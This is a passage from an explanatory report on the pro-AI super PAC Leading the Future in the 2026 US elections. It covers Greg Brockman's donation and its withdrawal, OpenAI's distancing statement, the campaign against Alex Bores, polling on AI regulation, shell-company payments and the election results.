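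OpenAI followed on 1 June with a formal statement, *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), which its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, previewed to employees that day. The company said that it had given nothing to super PACs, candidates or campaigns and that "no outside political group speaks for OpenAI". It said that it neither directed Leading the Future nor had "visibility into their operations". It also said that groups campaigning on AI should be honest about whom they represent and should avoid astroturfing, which Andreessen had accused the other side of doing.

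About ten days later, Brockman wrote to OpenAI's staff on the company's internal Slack. He said he felt "terrible" that the group "keeps reflecting on the company" and had become a distraction. He also said he had been thinking about "how to turn the ship on it" (Yildirim, 2026, *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*). He wrote that the couple had given $25 million and had "no plans to donate more at this time".

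He gave the effect on OpenAI and its staff as his reason, and by saying "at this time" he left open the possibility of a later gift. In the quoted passages, he did not say that he had changed his mind about AI policy or that the group was wrong about it. He made no public announcement. The New York Times reported the message on 30 September, and the couple's representative declined to comment.

Seven of his employees, meanwhile, gave more than $215,000 to an opposing super PAC, Guardrails Alliance, which supports candidates who want tighter safety rules for frontier AI companies, according to Fearn (2026) in *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President*. The donors included researchers who study AI's risks. Tech workers and unions had started Guardrails Alliance in June as a $5 million effort, according to Constantin (2026) in *Guardrails Alliance*.

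The employees' gifts came to less than one per cent of what the Brockmans had given, so they can't have mattered much as campaign money. They were probably more important as a public embarrassment, although Brockman had already written his message when Wired reported them in July. Guardrails Alliance attributes his reversal to pressure from inside and outside the company. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely 2026), which draws on internal Slack messages, credits employees. Brockman's message supports this view, since the problem he wrote about was the staff's distraction.

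### Whether the gift was personal

Brockman says he acted in a personal capacity, meaning that the couple spent their own money on their own judgement and that OpenAI neither paid nor made the decision. The federal filings support his claim about who paid. His critics inside OpenAI rely on the same principle, because the seven employees who gave to Guardrails Alliance also acted personally, and nobody took their gifts for company policy.

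Stan, citing The Wall Street Journal, writes that staff who objected to the Brockmans' gift saw it as an attempt by OpenAI's leadership to block AI regulation. The suspicion had some basis, since OpenAI had supported the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws and Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, took part in early conversations about founding Leading the Future. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reports that people in AI policy circles think Lehane chose Vlasto to help run the group. Neither OpenAI nor Leading the Future denied this when Transformer asked.

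Transformer also obtained a text message of 3 May 2026 in which Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, part of the network, wrote that four entities funded his project and that "OpenAI is just one of them". He later said that "the corporate funders all have a say" but dealt directly with Moffatt and Vlasto, whose organisation funds his.

Leamer may have been using "OpenAI" as shorthand for Brockman, but that would still mean someone running part of the network thought of the Brockmans' money as the company's. OpenAI's denial covers super PACs, candidates and campaigns but does not mention non-profits such as Build American AI. No public record shows a gift from OpenAI to Build American AI, but such a gift would not have to be publicly disclosed.

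On the other hand, OpenAI and the network were taking different approaches by mid-2026. *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue* (Stan, 2026) contrasts OpenAI's strategy of working state by state, which its strategist calls "reverse federalism", with the super PAC's campaign to override state laws. In September, Lehane said that OpenAI was backing two federal bills that would require AI companies to accept independent audits. If Leading the Future had been OpenAI's political arm, the two would probably have coordinated better.

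The claim that the gift was personal therefore holds up for the money, but it is less convincing as an account of the group's origins, given Lehane's part in them. OpenAI's statement that it does not direct the group is in the present tense, so it could be true even if one of its executives helped to set the group up.

### Joe Lonsdale and Ron Conway

Lonsdale, who co-founded the data analysis company Palantir, and Conway, a veteran investor in start-ups, appear in nearly every list of the network's backers. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC endorses three Dems* (2026) names both but quotes only Vlasto. Quiroz-Gutierrez and CryptoSlate named them at the launch but quoted neither. They may have explained their reasons elsewhere, but the organisation's arguments about growth, China and the patchwork are not evidence of what either man thinks. A donor can give $250,000 or $500,000 out of conviction,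 as a favour to other investors, or to keep some influence.

*Bleeding the Future*, from the boycott campaign QuitGPT, tells visitors that "ChatGPT & Palantir" built the super PAC, which attributes Brockman's and Lonsdale's gifts to their companies. Lonsdale's recorded money came from Lonsdale Enterprises, not Palantir.

### What the main donors would want from Congress

The differences between the main donors could matter once Congress has a bill to vote on, most clearly over independent audits of frontier models. A requirement to audit how a company develops and controls its models comes close to the regulation of research methods that Horowitz rejected in 2023, though his firm's position may have changed since then. Brockman and five other technology executives have signed a safety accord with the Trump administration that commits them to independent audits, according to the Taiwanese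 financial news site 鉅亨網's report *OpenAI總裁捐2500萬美元挺反監管陣營 安全承諾遭質疑*. Critics quickly contrasted that promise with his $25 million donation.

McCune and Brockman also talk about China differently. McCune presents AI as a race that the United States could lose through bad policy. When Shontell asked Brockman whether Washington should restrict Chinese open-source models, he replied that there should be more AI in the world and that start-ups must be able to flourish. He wanted better technical safeguards against copying by rivals, but said he had not fully decided what the policy on it should be.

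A federal law like the Obernolte and Trahan draft, with its audits every six months, might therefore suit Brockman better than Andreessen and Horowitz. Andreessen and Horowitz are also the donors who kept giving. If donors' views shape what Leading the Future asks of Congress, the case against regulating how companies develop AI probably influences those requests more than Brockman's case for an oversight body.

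## Why spend on elections, and what the 2026 races show

Josh Vlasto's main reason for spending on elections to get a national framework, rather than only on research and lobbying, is that the other side was already organised. When the network launched, he told The Washington Post that people who fear AI could threaten human survival were a formidable opponent and had spent a decade building think tanks and policy organisations. He and Zac Moffatt also present the network as bipartisan, and its non-profit says the public wants a uniform national approach.

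### A counterweight to the safety groups

Vlasto's argument is strongest when it is about whom legislators hear from. Few legislators are experts on AI, so they depend on people who bring them research and draft bills. If most of those people have shared one view of the risks for ten years, the resulting laws will probably reflect that view even if it is wrong. Investors who disagree have as much right to organise as anyone else.

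Some evidence supports this. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that favours AI regulation, helped coordinate the opposition that defeated the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, quotes Adam Kovacevich, a former Google policy executive who founded the technology trade group Chamber of Progress. He sees Leading the Future as a direct response to Anthropic's work on AI legislation and doubts it would have existed otherwise.

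But the safety groups had built think tanks, and in August 2025 their side had no election fund comparable to Leading the Future. When Public First appeared three months later, Brad Carson called it a "countervailing voice", so each network now describes itself as a counterweight to the other.

Leading the Future has raised more than Public First, but its side has not spent more. By late June 2026, super PACs favouring stronger safeguards had spent nearly $28 million, and those favouring lighter rules had spent $22 million, according to Rogelberg. Stan puts spending by all AI super PACs over the whole cycle at $79 million, and Leading the Future's $37.6 million is just under half of that. Spending by the two sides was therefore roughly balanced by November, although it had not been when Vlasto first made his argument.

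Campaign Legal Center objects to spending by both sides, so more spending by one to counter the other would not answer its objection. It counts more than $180 million in political donations from AI companies, executives and investors, including Anthropic and the Brockmans, and argues that this money drowns out ordinary voters.

### What the public wants

Nathan Leamer of Build American AI said there was "broad public demand for congressional action and a uniform national approach to AI" when he launched the non-profit's $10 million campaign in November 2025. The campaign bought television, digital and social media ads and planned 10,000 calls to lawmakers' offices in its first week, according to a CNBC report reproduced by Newsio. Advocacy groups often organise such calls, but the calls are weak evidence that the demand existed before the campaign.

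Polling supports what Leamer says about government action. In September 2026, the polling centre AP-NORC asked 2,140 adults how important various aims should be in the US government's approach to AI. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that about eight in ten said keeping AI under human control was extremely or very important, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. The respondents came from a panel designed to represent the whole country, and the margin of error was 2.9 percentage points.

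The published results do not cover whether Congress or the states should set the rules, so they neither confirm nor refute the "uniform" part of his claim. That part could well be popular. Even Alex Bores said on CNBC that the country should eventually have a federal AI standard, but he objected to stopping the states before Congress had acted.

Whatever its support for a national rule, the public does not seem to want a light one. In the same poll, 64 per cent said AI was developing too quickly and 8 per cent too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Even among Republicans, 54 per cent said too quickly. Only about half of adults gave high importance to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China, two of the network's main arguments.

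Other polls have similar results but are less directly relevant. Campaign Legal Center cites a Gallup finding that 70 per cent of Americans oppose AI data centres in their own area, mostly out of concern for the environment and quality of life. Someone could hold that view and still want lenient rules for AI models. The polling firm Data for Progress found that about three-quarters of likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio would be less likely to support a candidate if they knew an AI super PAC had backed that candidate. Guardrails Alliance, which opposes Leading the Future, paid for that poll.

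None of this means that voters choose candidates based on their positions on AI. Rogelberg reports that more than 6,000 people surveyed by Blue Rose Research ranked AI only 29th in importance among 39 issues, though it had risen faster than any other.

### The race against Alex Bores

In November 2025, Leading the Future named Alex Bores as its first target. Bores had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running in the Democratic primary for the Manhattan congressional seat that Jerry Nadler was giving up. *The Campaign to Take Down Alex Bores Is Just the Beginning*, a March 2026 Politico feature, describes the ads that followed.

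The first ad, in December, was about Bores's bill. It warned of a "chaotic patchwork of state rules" that would crush innovation, cost jobs and fail to keep people safe. It also linked Bores to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence to direct charity and includes many people worried about AI. It showed Sam Bankman-Fried, a former funder of the movement, in prison for fraud that had nothing to do with the bill. Vlasto said the aim was to present Bores as an "outlier" and part of a "doomer" ecosystem. Bores did raise about $420,000 from donors connected to AI safety groups in the last quarter of 2025.

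The second ad came six weeks later and attacked Bores for "building and selling the tech for ICE", the federal immigration enforcement agency. He worked at Palantir from 2014 to 2019 and towards the end helped lead its federal government partnerships. Bores said he never worked on the ICE contract and left because he objected to it. His campaign sent the network a cease-and-desist letter alleging false statements. By then, according to City & State, the network had spent $326,000 on this ad and nearly $120,000 on the first.

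The network's ads attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir, which Joe Lonsdale, one of the network's backers, co-founded. There is no sign that Lonsdale's money funded those ads, because his recorded gift went to American Mission and Think Big paid for the ads.

Vlasto defended the choice by saying that immigration enforcement would be "a potent issue" in a Democratic primary and that the group would run whatever campaign was most effective. Political consultants normally work by that standard, and a candidate's past jobs are a fair subject for an ad. But a voter who turned against Bores because of ICE was not expressing an opinion on AI regulation.

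Public First's super PAC answered with an ad saying that "right-wing billionaires" were trying to buy the seat. Bores lost on 23 June to Micah Lasher, another state assemblyman, who received 39 per cent of the vote. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* reports that Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supports a moratorium on building data centres. In his victory speech, he told the AI companies that he would not take his cues from either of them.

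Published totals for AI money in the race range from $21.3 million to $27 million. The sources agree that Leading the Future spent between $8 million and $8.2 million against Bores, but differ on how much was spent supporting him. Sledge's $21.3 million total covers only Leading the Future and Public First, which implies that Public First spent about $13 million. Stan's figure for Public First is about $15 million, perhaps because it includes later filings. Rogelberg's $27 million total includes $19 million from all the super PACs that favour stronger safeguards, so groups other than Public First probably spent $4 million to $6 million.

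The result is hard to credit to the network, because observers already expected Lasher to win and the former mayor Michael Bloomberg put $10 million behind him. Together, Bloomberg's money for Lasher and Leading the Future's spending against Bores came to about $18 million, close to the $19 million spent for Bores.

Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group that supports AI safety laws, told Axios that the attacks had helped Bores. He said Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved and finished within a few thousand votes of winning. The attention probably helped, but so did $19 million of advertising supporting him, which Calvin left out. Asked about the loss, Vlasto said only that the group would keep backing candidates who support a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails".

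### Whether the money is meant to frighten legislators

Critics think the ads were meant to influence politicians elsewhere. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation told The Washington Post at the launch that lawmakers only had to know that $100 million was available for attack ads. Adam Billen of Encode AI told Politico that the network wanted "to scare other legislators into submission". A week before the primary, Bores (2026) asked in The Nation whether having a say in AI meant "political destruction".

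Kovacevich, who is closer to the industry, also thinks these campaigns are partly a signal to other politicians. Singling out one legislator as an "outlier" would warn others whether or not Vlasto meant it to, though he has not said that he wants to frighten anyone.

There is a more innocent explanation for most of the spending. Brian Roberts, a government professor at the University of Texas at Austin, told The Texas Tribune that the AI super PACs were trying "to elect kindred spirits", not to change opponents' minds. Nearly four-fifths of Leading the Future's spending supported candidates. Bores was the only person it spent money to defeat, though one well-known example may be enough to deter others.

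Some legislators did feel threatened. Monique Priestley, a Vermont state representative who works on technology laws, told Politico that the attention was "terrifying", but also said it had made her and about 20 colleagues in other states more willing to help each other. The threat does not seem to have stopped them. Illinois later passed the strictest of the three frontier laws. In Utah, Doug Fiefia won his race for the state Senate after criticising AI super PACs and refusing to back away from AI safety.

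The network could still have discouraged legislators from leading on AI. Leading the Future did not target Lasher, who co-sponsored the same act as Bores. An ambitious state legislator might conclude that voting for an AI bill is safe but being its main author is dangerous. This effect would be hard to detect because nobody records the bills that legislators decide not to write.

### Support for both parties

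The network's claim to be bipartisan accurately describes where its money went, since a little over a third of what it spent supporting candidates was for Democrats.

The network has also backed candidates who support some regulation of AI. Axios reported that it endorsed three Democratic members of Congress, Val Hoyle of Oregon, Rob Menendez of New Jersey and Ritchie Torres of New York, who had all said that AI needs regulating. Their reasons included privacy, security, jobs and the environment. According to Hashim and Irwin, the network also spent $200,000 on Representative Nathaniel Moran, a co-sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act.

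A charitable explanation is that Leading the Future cares mainly about having one national rule and will work with people who want that rule to be fairly strict. Or it may simply want allies in Congress, and supporting members who are likely to win anyway is a cheap way to gain them. The endorsements fit both explanations, but they are evidence against the idea that the network opposes everyone who wants AI regulated.

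The network was less even-handed in its largest general-election spending, which backed the Republican Darline Graham in a competitive Senate race while Democrats were trying to win control of the chamber. Hashim and Irwin argue that partisan moves like this alienated donors drawn by the network's bipartisan message. They cite Ron Conway, a major Democratic donor, whose employee Jay Carney said in October that Conway regretted giving to the network.

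### What the ads and the spending reports leave out

Leading the Future tells reporters that it exists to shape AI policy, but its ads often leave AI out. In *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, Koltai (2026) studied more than 300 online video ad campaigns by the two rival networks and found that many did not mention AI. American Mission aired its "MAGA warrior" ad in Texas while Think Big told Utah voters that the Democrat Ben McAdams had "fought back against MAGA".

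Public First's super PACs did the same, praising or criticising Trump depending on the audience, so the practice is better evidence about super PACs in general than about Leading the Future. It also makes sense as a way to win votes, because voters rank AI low among their concerns. But it fits poorly with Leamer's claim about public demand, because if lighter national rules were popular, candidates would gain from ads that promised them.

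The payments through Delaware companies are a separate problem, because federal law requires a super PAC to report whom it pays. Campaign Legal Center's *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending* says that Think Big reported paying 96.8 per cent of its disbursements to a new company called Lantern Production Consultants, and that American Mission reported paying 94.4 per cent to another, Summit Ridge Media Group. Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026) reports that the two companies were formed on the same day and give mail centres as their official locations.

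By late October the two companies had received a total of $38.7 million, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of The Intercept's figures. Campaign Legal Center suspects that established consultants did the actual work and wanted to hide their involvement. One reason might be that political consultants usually work for one party and could lose clients by joining a bipartisan effort. Leading the Future has said that its tactics are legal. The FEC has not ruled on the complaint because it has too few members in office.

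### The results

As of July, CNBC counted 28 candidates the network had backed. Of these, 25 had won their primaries, two had not yet had theirs, and one, Jesse Jackson Jr. in Illinois, had lost. Bores, whom the network opposed, had also lost.

The general election went worse. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on it, mostly in safe seats, according to a Wired report that Stan cites. The main exception was South Carolina, where its super PACs spent $4.8 million on Graham. She lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, puts the South Carolina spending at nearly $4.1 million. That figure was published the morning after the vote, a day before Stan's, so late filings may explain the difference. White also reports that the Republican Laurie Buckhout lost in North Carolina after the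 network spent $509,000 on her primary.

Voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures that night, according to Stan. Most Republicans whom either side's super PACs had backed in the closest races also lost, which suggests that a bad year for Republicans hurt both networks.

A high win rate is weak evidence of influence if the candidates were likely to win anyway. Suppose a group gives money to 28 candidates who each have a 90 per cent chance of winning without it. On average, about 25 will win even if the money has no effect. Fairshake advertised a success rate of about 92 per cent, but White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, shows that its side won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite and only 10 of the 18 competitive races.

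The same criticism is not entirely fair to Leading the Future's spending in primaries. A seat that is safe for one party in November may have had a crowded primary in the spring, and that primary in effect chooses the member of Congress. The Texas Tribune found that American Mission concentrated on open seats like these and paid for nearly half of the advertising for Gober in his primary. Its money could well have made a difference there. In other cases it backed a candidate who was already ahead, such as Tom Sell, who won 40 per cent in the first round before the group spent $579,000 on his runoff.

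Spending can also get politicians' attention without changing who wins. Ian Vandewalker of the Brennan Center for Justice told The Texas Tribune that politicians notice who spends on their behalf, and may fear angering an industry that will spend again. That influence would show up in votes on AI bills, but the members elected in November don't take office until January 2027. They will serve under Democratic majorities, while most of the money the network spent supporting candidates went to Republicans.

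Stan reports that in October, before the general election, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said AI money in politics was clearly not working. Altman had a reason to say so, since OpenAI had spent months distancing itself from Greg Brockman's gift. The loss in South Carolina a month later was consistent with his view, although the open primaries in Texas may be an exception.
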